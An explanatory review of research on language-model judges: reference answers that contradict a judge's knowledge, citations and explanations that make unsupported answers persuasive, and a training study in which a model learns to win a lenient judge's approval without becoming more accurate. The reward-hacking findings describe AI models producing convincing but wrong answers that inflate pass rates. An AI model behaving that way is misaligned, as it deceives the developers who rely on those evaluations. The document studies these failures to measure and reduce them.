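In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on, first as written and then with the names masked by placeholders. The model judged 42.1% of the true claims to be true as written, but only 13.1% when they were masked. For "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", its probability of "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and the model called nearly all the masked claims false.

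Masking also makes a claim vaguer, which could explain the drop even if the model remembered nothing. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. With masking, the share of true claims it recognized rose from 39% to 69%. For phi-4, a second recent model, the share fell from 28% to 4%, much as it had for Qwen.

The models saw no evidence in this test, so it shows that names prompt them to recall outcomes, but it can't show that they would rely on those memories over a source. When Lu and Setiawan did give Qwen evidence that predated each claim, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 75.3% without any, so it made at least some use of the text. A small classifier that they trained on Qwen's internal representations did slightly better without the evidence, but they had compressed those representations heavily and may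 have lost the evidence in doing so.

### Swapping the reference answer

A more direct test is to give the judge a text that contradicts its own knowledge and see whether its verdict follows the text. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this with short reference answers instead of passages. It used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), PopQA and SciQ (science exam questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly their answers go out of date.

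The researchers replaced each reference answer with a false one, in two main ways. In a random swap, the new answer came from another question in the same dataset and was of the same type. For example, the reference answer for the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake a person might make, and the researchers kept it only if none of the judges rated it correct. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference. This gives four pairings of reference and answer, shown here for an item that asks what Iceland is made up of.

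| Reference | Answer to judge | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes (original) | Volcanoes | Accept |
| Volcanoes (original) | Glaciers | Reject |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Glaciers | Accept |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Volcanoes | Reject |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, calculated separately for each kind of reference. With o for original and s for swapped:

- accuracy(o) = ½ × (share of o answers accepted + share of s answers rejected), when the reference is o
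- accuracy(s) = ½ × (share of s answers accepted + share of o answers rejected), when the reference is s
- gap = accuracy(o) − accuracy(s)

Lee and colleagues call this difference the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and knows all the true answers would score 100% with the original references and 0% after the swap. One that rejects every answer after the swap would score 50% there.

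The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, three Llama models, and seven Qwen models, two of which reason at length before they answer. All did worse on every dataset after random swaps, though GPT-5 only slightly. The table shows seven of them on SciQ, where the drops were generally largest. The last two columns cover judgments made with the swapped reference. A perfect judge would score 100% in every column.

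| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Answers matching the swapped reference: accepted | True answers contradicting it: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
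| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

GPT-4o's main error was rejecting answers that matched the reference it was given, which it did 86% of the time. It also rejected 85.5% of the true answers, so it wasn't simply replacing the reference with its own answer. It seems to have accepted only answers that matched both the reference and its own answer, and almost none do after the reference is swapped.

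The small Qwen model with reasoning did nearly the opposite. It accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the reference, but it also falsely accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted it, as if agreeing with either the reference or the facts were enough. Its accuracy of 58.3% was close to GPT-4.1's 56.7%, although the two judges made different mistakes. Qwen-2.5-72B made both kinds of mistake and came closest to grading from its own beliefs.

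Lee and colleagues argue that the judge's task is to apply the reference even when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge, so rejecting "126 campuses" is a mistake. A human grader might also suspect a misprint in the answer key, though, and the standard prompt didn't warn the judge that such conflicts could occur. Applying the reference is also more practical, because the judge in this test returned a single letter, and a developer couldn't have distinguished an objection to the answer key from an ordinary wrong answer.

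### How strongly the judge believes otherwise

To test whether swapped references confuse judges in general, Lee and colleagues took the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, the original reference for the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". With these swaps, the gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared, so the judges could use a changed reference when it matched their own answer.

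The control is not entirely clean. The judge disagreed with the original reference here, so if disbelief always caused errors, it should have done worse with the original than with the swap, but it did about equally well with both. Perhaps the judge's beliefs were weak on these questions, or the original and swapped answers were often close in meaning, as in the example.

Other comparisons suggest that the strength of the belief matters. Random swaps, which tend to be absurd, did more damage than plausible ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77.1% after plausible swaps and 49.8% after random ones. Swapping in a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, widened the gap more than swapping in an obscure one. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

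Overriding the source is less of a risk in systems that retrieve company policies or recent news, since a judge seldom has strong prior knowledge about those. The risk is greater when a source contradicts something well known, as when a new medical guideline reverses the old advice.

### A test with obscure facts

If weak beliefs do little harm, a test with facts that models barely know should find a small effect. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, though they were studying models that write text more than models that judge it. They collected facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia pages and made false versions by swapping names, places and dates. Nine models then turned the facts into sentences, and a judge, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each sentence was to its input on a scale from 1 to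 5.

The false input lowered the average rating by only 0.049 points. Clear cases of a writer overriding its input were rare. In one, the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date.

The result is more consistent with the swapped-reference tests than it first appears. The best of the nine models correctly classified the input as factual, false or fictional only 54% of the time, so most of the false facts probably didn't conflict with any firm belief. The task is also close to copying, and Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that contradicting a model's beliefs does little harm when it only has to extract a sentence from a passage, but much more when it has to answer a question in its own words.

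Kochelka and colleagues also checked the judge, Kimi, for bias by comparing its ratings with their own on the same 648 sentences. Kimi's ratings were more generous than theirs by 0.35 points when the input was true and by 0.16 when it was false. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the effect they were trying to measure, and it could mean that the judge rates believable material more leniently. But when they asked Kimi which sentences were counterfactual, its ratings were about 0.28 points more generous than the human ones on the sentences it identified as counterfactual, and only 0.05 on those it identified as factual. Belief in the material therefore probably doesn't explain why Kimi's ratings were more generous for true input.

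The study would have reached a different conclusion with a different judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the estimated effect of false input was 0.177 points, more than three times the estimate with Kimi. DeepSeek's ratings also matched the human ratings less closely, so Kochelka and colleagues relied on Kimi. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek might have attributed the whole difference to the writers, when part of it came from the judge.

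### Whether stronger judges resist their beliefs

Larger models aren't reliably better at following the reference. On NQ-Open, Lee and colleagues found a bigger gap for Qwen-2.5-32B than for Qwen-2.5-7B, and a bigger one for Qwen-3-30B than for Qwen-3-4B. A larger model may follow instructions better, but it also has more stored knowledge that can conflict with the reference.

Training a model to reason made much more difference. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy on SciQ after random swaps was 49.3% without reasoning and 85.2% with it. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. With reasoning, the model accepted 94.4% of matching answers, up from 14.7%, but it rejected 74.6% of contradicting ones, down from 83.9%. The 4-billion-parameter version mostly exchanged one error for the other. With reasoning, it accepted 92.7% of matching answers, up from 18.3%, but it rejected only 24.0% of contradicting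 ones, down from 91.2%. That could be worse for a validator that releases answers to customers, because more contradicting answers would get through.

Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning does not reliably narrow the gap. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o, which started with a gap of 48.7 points on SciQ with random swaps. Telling it to grade only by the reference cut the gap to 34.1, while adding worked examples with swapped references left it at 49.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 66.2, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts gave 65.4. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning narrowed the gap from 22.0 points to 17.8, and the majority vote brought it down to 11.8.

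A gap of 66.2 points means that accuracy after the swap was at most 33.8%. GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, even if it rejected every answer that matched the reference. With the standard prompt, it accepted 14.5%. So the reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to grade by its own answer. In one case, the swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the answer that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found this kind of override in all of them.

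GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, came close to solving the problem. Its largest gap in any of the eight comparisons was 2.8 points. Most of its errors on SciQ were false accepts. After random swaps, it rejected 1.2% of the answers that matched the reference and accepted 8.2% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is the newest judge in the study, so these results don't directly cover today's leading models.

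Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 answers and found a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79, versus 0.90 between the human annotators. One passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, the reference answer was "Yes", and the answer under review repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect, but they base this on how GPT-5.2 answers questions and didn't test it as a judge.

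Those question-answering results do show that a recent model can have trouble separating its own knowledge from its source. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible passage than with one that matched its knowledge. When it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a matching passage to 33.7% with a plausible one that contradicted its knowledge. So a plausible passage can override the model's knowledge even when the model is told to ignore the passage.

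Judges of harmful content can similarly override the rules they are given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered definitions of what counts as unsafe. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on one set of prompts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers kept the new definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could evidently follow the new definitions, but the familiar labels led them to apply the old ones. Unlike tests that swap the reference, this one concerns norms, and a developer may want a safety judge whose norms are hard to change. But a developer who writes their own policy into the prompt may get the policy the model learned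 in training instead.

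## How citations and explanations make unsupported answers persuasive

A citation or an explanation can make a claim more persuasive without giving any evidence for it. Suppose the shop's assistant replies "30 days, but sale items are final" and links to the returns page. The link is real and relevant, so the reply looks checked, but the page doesn't mention sale items. The assistant might instead add an explanation, such as "Shops discount these items to clear stock, so they don't take them back." That gives the reader a reason to accept the claim, but no evidence that this shop has such a rule.

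### How people respond to citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) studied which cited answers people prefer. They ran a website where users asked two unnamed models with web search the same question and could vote for the better reply. In seven weeks, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

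For 780 of the conversations, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash split the replies into claims and pair each claim with the page it cited. The model then read the page and labeled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The "irrelevant" group included loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond the content of the cited page, so the link in the shop's reply would probably belong there.

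The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score s and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. They added a term for the difference in a feature of the replies, such as the number of citations:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + β × (normalized difference in the feature)

A positive β means that users tended to prefer the reply with more of that feature, after controlling for which models wrote the two replies. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the usual reading of such a model, one unit of normalized difference multiplies a reply's odds of winning by about 1.34 and 1.31, respectively. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect. Across the whole dataset, β was 0.209 for the total number of citations and 0.334 for length.

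Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A reply with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or cover more ground, and users may have been voting for those qualities. The votes are also noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Two randomized experiments avoid the first problem by changing the citations while keeping the answer the same. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews, some with reference links and some without. The links made people trust the answers more, and hallucinated or broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so they weren't simply paying less attention. When the nine topics were analyzed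 separately, trust rose significantly for only three, which did not include vaccine schedules or gun control.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one, or five. Some got pages from a web search for the text of the answer, and others got random pages from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations did no better than one. (The relevant pages didn't necessarily support the answer either, because the search ran after ChatGPT had written it.)

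Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, and checking meant just hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Answers whose random citations they had checked averaged a rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing the address may have cancelled the benefit of the citations, but people who already doubted an answer were probably also more likely to check.

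### An audit from 2023

If few readers check citations, it matters a lot whether the citations support the answers, and in early 2023 many did not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Human raters first scored each answer for usefulness, then opened the cited pages and applied the attribution standard of Rashkin and colleagues.

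| System | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Average | 4.50 | 74.5% | 51.5% |

YouChat seemed the most useful of the four, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. The audit found a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and the accuracy of citations, but the four pairs of averages in the table are enough to produce it. The correlation compares four products, so it can't show that a badly cited answer from any one of them seemed more useful than a well cited one.

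Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that copying was the cause. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the answer didn't address the question. Systems that kept less closely to the pages they cited could address the question, but with less support from those pages.

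### How model judges respond to signs of authority

Model judges have similar weaknesses. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies which found that signs of authority, eloquent writing and attractive formatting all affect their verdicts. A label alone can also change a verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges chose between two responses, one labeled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then chose again with the labels swapped. On one dataset, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts toward the "new" response by 16% and Gemini's by 4%.

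The effect of invented citations is harder to isolate. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test in which a Llama model adds fictitious research to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford study in *Nature*, without changing the answer's main claim. The same model rewrites the correct answer in a casual, hedging style. The pair is hard to judge, but if the judge picks the wrong answer, the test can't show whether the citations or the hedging caused the mistake.

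A judge that can gather its own evidence may still defer to authority. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert. That judge scored the work 0.70 and wrongly failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

### Arguments for and against an answer

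Explanations affect people and models in much the same way, with one exception. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, keeping the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against every answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The argument for it was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against was that people often share them. Neither argument adds any facts about the person in the question.

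People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings, and 17 models produced another 13,600. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those given without any argument, for the half of the questions about social situations. Results on the other half were similar.

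| Raters | Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| People | Wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI models | Correct | +0.26 | −1.70 | −0.60 |
| OpenAI models | Wrong | +0.88 | −0.74 | +0.16 |
| Other models | Correct | +0.42 | −1.09 | −0.32 |
| Other models | Wrong | +0.82 | −0.45 | +0.22 |

The exception is in the first row, where an argument for a correct answer made people rate it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound doubtful. The raters may also have differed, since the human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Comparing ratings after arguments for and against an answer avoids that problem, and the effect is still large. People rated wrong answers 2.81 on average after an argument for them and 1.85 after an argument against them.

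The arguments also made correct and wrong answers harder to tell apart. People rated correct answers about 1.8 points above wrong ones without the arguments, but only 1.0 above when each answer came with an argument in its favor. For OpenAI's models, the gap fell from 1.7 to 1.1. Correct answers had less room to rise on the five-point scale, which explains some of the drop in the models' gap but not in the people's, because people rated correct answers lower when they came with arguments.

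Here the judges rated plausibility and had no source to consult. A judge given evidence might be harder to persuade.

### When the judge can check the evidence

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images as the evidence. Fourteen models judged 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones to questions about charts, medical scans and other pictures. The judges saw the image each time, and only the explanation attached to the answer changed. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the explanations except the vacuous one, which was a fixed template.

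| Explanation | What it contains | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A justification written for this answer afterward | −0.39 |
| Step by step | The reasoning that the model wrote along with this answer | −0.45 |
| Persuasive | That reasoning, rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques | −0.39 |
| Vacuous | General remarks about examining the image carefully | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | Step-by-step reasoning about another question in the same field | +0.95 |

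The judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, 70.3% with a plain explanation, 71.4% with step-by-step reasoning, and 70.1% with a persuasive explanation. Explanations also reduced the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to about 12%. Balanced accuracy fell only from about 0.60 to just under 0.59, so a developer tracking only that number would have missed the rise in accepted wrong answers.

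The last column of the table comes from signal detection theory, which separates how willing a judge is to accept answers from how well it tells right ones from wrong ones. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then:

- criterion c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]
- discriminability d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

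A judge with a lower c accepts more answers, both supported and unsupported, while a higher d′ means the judge is better at telling the two apart.

Adding a vacuous explanation, to test whether the mere presence of explanatory text matters, did not make judges more lenient. The mismatched explanation kept the style and vocabulary of a real one but gave no argument for the answer being judged. For a question about which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per capita, it discussed Tajikistan's share of the disease burden. With mismatched explanations, judges rejected 31 percentage points more of the right answers than with no explanation. This control isn't neutral, because reasoning about the wrong chart is a fair ground for suspicion. But the two controls together suggest that leniency depends on an argument for the particular answer.

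Across the 41 techniques, Cai and colleagues found no correlation between how rhetorical an explanation sounded and how much it swayed the judges. For example, threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and a technique that just packs in information lowered it by 14.4.

The effect varied widely among judges. When the judges saw explanations, the rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. It rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the proprietary judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

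The labels in this experiment record whether an answer was correct, which for a question about a chart is nearly the same as whether the chart supports it. The two can differ for a medical scan, because a judge also needs knowledge that isn't in the picture. The judges didn't assess whether a text passage supported a claim, so the size of the effect could be different for text.

### Whether explanations mislead judges or inform them

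An explanation can point out a detail that the judge overlooked, in which case the judge is right to become more lenient. The vacuous and mismatched controls can't rule out this possibility, because useful information would also be specific to the answer.

Comparing right answers with wrong ones is a better test. If explanations helped the judges tell the two apart, acceptance should rise more for right answers, and d′ should go up. With plain explanations, acceptance rose by 10.7 points for right answers and 12.7 for wrong ones. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09 for the three kinds of plausible explanation, too small to distinguish from zero. So the typical judge accepted answers more readily without getting better at telling which were right.

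GPT-5.6 Luna's results come closest to supporting the charitable reading, that explanations help a model tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain explanations raised the share of wrong answers it rejected from 28.1% to 38.5% and lowered the share of right answers it rejected from 22.6% to 16.7%. But on a second set of images, explanations made Luna more likely to accept wrong answers too.

Persuasive explanations also led judges to accept more wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves. Cai and colleagues took 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. The judges rejected 84% of these answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. The set contained only wrong answers, so it can't show whether d′ changed, but an explanation for a deliberately wrong answer offers little useful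 information to a judge that already knows the right one.

Judges even accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when those answers came with a plausible explanation. They accepted 10% when the explanation was vacuous, which gives a rough idea of how many verdicts would have changed anyway because the researchers shuffled the answer options each time.

The second set of images included something close to a misleading citation. The questions asked about objects in a photograph, and in one condition a red box marked the object that the answer named, even when the answer was wrong. The box did mark that object, just as the shop's returns page is about returns. Judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and the box.

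Telling the judge to be conservative, or to work out its own answer first, helped on average but not reliably. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

The effect may be larger in ordinary use, where an answer and its explanation usually appear in a single piece of text. When Cai and colleagues combined them, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when they were separate. GPT-5.4 mini produced these effects just by following a prompt, without having been trained to persuade a judge.

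## Training a model against a judge of plausibility

A judge's occasional mistakes do more harm when someone uses its verdicts to select or reward answers. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers. If a model writes 16 wrong answers to a question and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A system that returns whichever answer the judge accepts will then answer more than half of such questions wrongly.

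Training has a similar effect, but it also changes the answers. If the shop rewards its assistant for replies that a blind judge accepts, "30 days, but sale items are final" gets the same reward as "30 days". Training makes rewarded replies more likely, so the assistant may add more rules that merely sound right. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better, which can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone.

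### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers are whole numbers. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both writer and judge. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model judges each answer. It sees the question, the final answer and the reasoning, but no reference answer. It gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
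3. Zhou pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question, and trains the model to make the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. This method is called direct preference optimization.

Separately, a program checked whether the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions exactly matched the correct numbers. Neither the writer nor the judge saw the results.

After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the test answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. These figures are averages over three runs. When training continued to five rounds, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

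Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a short format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it got 84% right on a related set of problems. The experiment therefore represents a model working near the limit of its ability, and grade-school math is just a convenient way to create that situation.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

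Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-accept rate, and r its false-alarm rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − r of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so:

- pass rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f
- gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − ar

After training, accuracy was about 0.20. In one of the three runs, the judge accepted 0.906 of the wrong answers and 0.965 of the correct ones, so r, the share of correct answers it rejected, was 0.035. These rates give a gap of 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The measured gap averaged 0.735 over all three runs.

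Before training, accuracy (a) was 0.209, f was 0.651 and r was 0.036, so the same formula gives a gap of 0.51. The judge was already overstating accuracy by 51 percentage points, and training added about 23 more. Nearly all of the increase came from a rise in f, since a and r hardly changed.

The figures also help explain why accuracy didn't improve. Before training, about 72% of the test answers the judge accepted were wrong (0.791 × 0.651 / 0.716). If the training questions were similar, most of the answers the model learned to prefer were wrong too.

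The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but if a is the model's current accuracy, the bound is true by arithmetic. If a is the accuracy before training, the bound can fail only if training made the model less accurate. The experiments are more informative about how close the gap comes to the bound than about whether the bound holds.

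| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short format | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, short format | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

If a model is usually right, its gap can't be large even when the judge is lenient, so a small gap doesn't show that the judge is good. With reasoning, the gap was only 0.086, yet the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

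### What changed during training

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient rather than the answers more convincing. Zhou therefore had a copy of the judge from before training assess the new answers. On a subset of 128 test questions, this copy accepted 65% of the model's original wrong answers and 89% of its new ones. The acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The 8B model accepted the largest share of the new answers even though it was the strictest judge of the original ones.

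The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so the model hadn't simply learned to pad its answers. These answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

Zhou also repeated the training with the exact-match check as the reward, keeping the method and data the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. With the judge as the reward, the judge's pass rate had risen by 14 points while accuracy had stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

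The judge's pass rate didn't always rise. On TruthfulQA, the judge accepted fewer answers than were true. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, but fell to 60% and 64% in the other two. Accuracy was about 24% throughout, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy was large even in those two runs, although training hadn't widened it. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Zhou concludes that chance partly determines whether a model starts to exploit its judge, so a developer who saw no inflation in a single run could have been lucky.

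### Selecting answers without training

Selection alone can produce the same problem. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the judge picks one. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 16 programs per problem, and ran hidden tests to check whether each one worked. Qwen3-1.7B both wrote and judged the programs. It could reason at length, so the low accuracy came from the difficulty of the problems.

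With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that worked. When the judge could choose from 16 programs per problem, the gap was 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. When the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the gap was 38 points.

Prompt wording mattered even more for some judges. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate for the programs it chose was 11 points below the share that worked, but with a more lenient prompt it was 72 points above that share.

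### Stricter prompts, larger judges and panels

The judge's standard prompt already included an instruction to solve each problem independently. Zhou tried a stronger version, usually called a recompute prompt, with instructions to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training.

Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers, although the model had trained only against itself. The table shows how judges rated its answers to the full test set in one run. Balanced accuracy is calculated from Zhou's figures.

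| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Balanced accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.66 | 0.54 |

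The last three judges unanimously accepted a wrong answer 55% of the time in this run, and 65% on average over three runs. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have done so about 47% of the time (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Requiring all three to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to one shared quality, how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. Each qᵢ(s) stays the same or rises as s rises. If the judges are otherwise independent, the false-accept rate of a panel whose members must all agree is:

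E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

E is the average over wrong answers. The left side is at least as large as the right because all three probabilities tend to be higher for plausible answers.

The argument also applies to majority votes, averages and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. If a wrong answer is so plausible that every judge is nearly certain to accept it, any such rule will almost certainly accept it too. Training makes the model produce more of these answers.

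As predicted, each pair of judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. This shows why adding more judges of plausibility doesn't solve the problem. Panels can still help, since a panel may be stricter than most of its members, and panels that check factual claims need their own measurements.

Training against the panel made the problem worse. When the model was rewarded only if all three judges accepted its answer, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in the reward, accepted 85% after training, up from 56%, and accuracy didn't change. Training the Qwen model against Llama alone also left a gap of 40 points.

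### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge could still see the model's answer, but accepted it only if the two matched. On the 128-question subset, the false-accept rate fell from 71.9% with the recompute prompt to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the rate was 3.5%.

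Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers before training and 1.0% after. It also accepted 97% of the correct answers.

This method has a bound of its own. If the judge solves the problem independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer itself. So:

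false-accept rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy in solving the problems

The judge's accuracy here is measured on the problems the model got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them, so its false-accept rate should be at most 7%. The measured rate is even lower because two wrong answers to a math problem rarely match.

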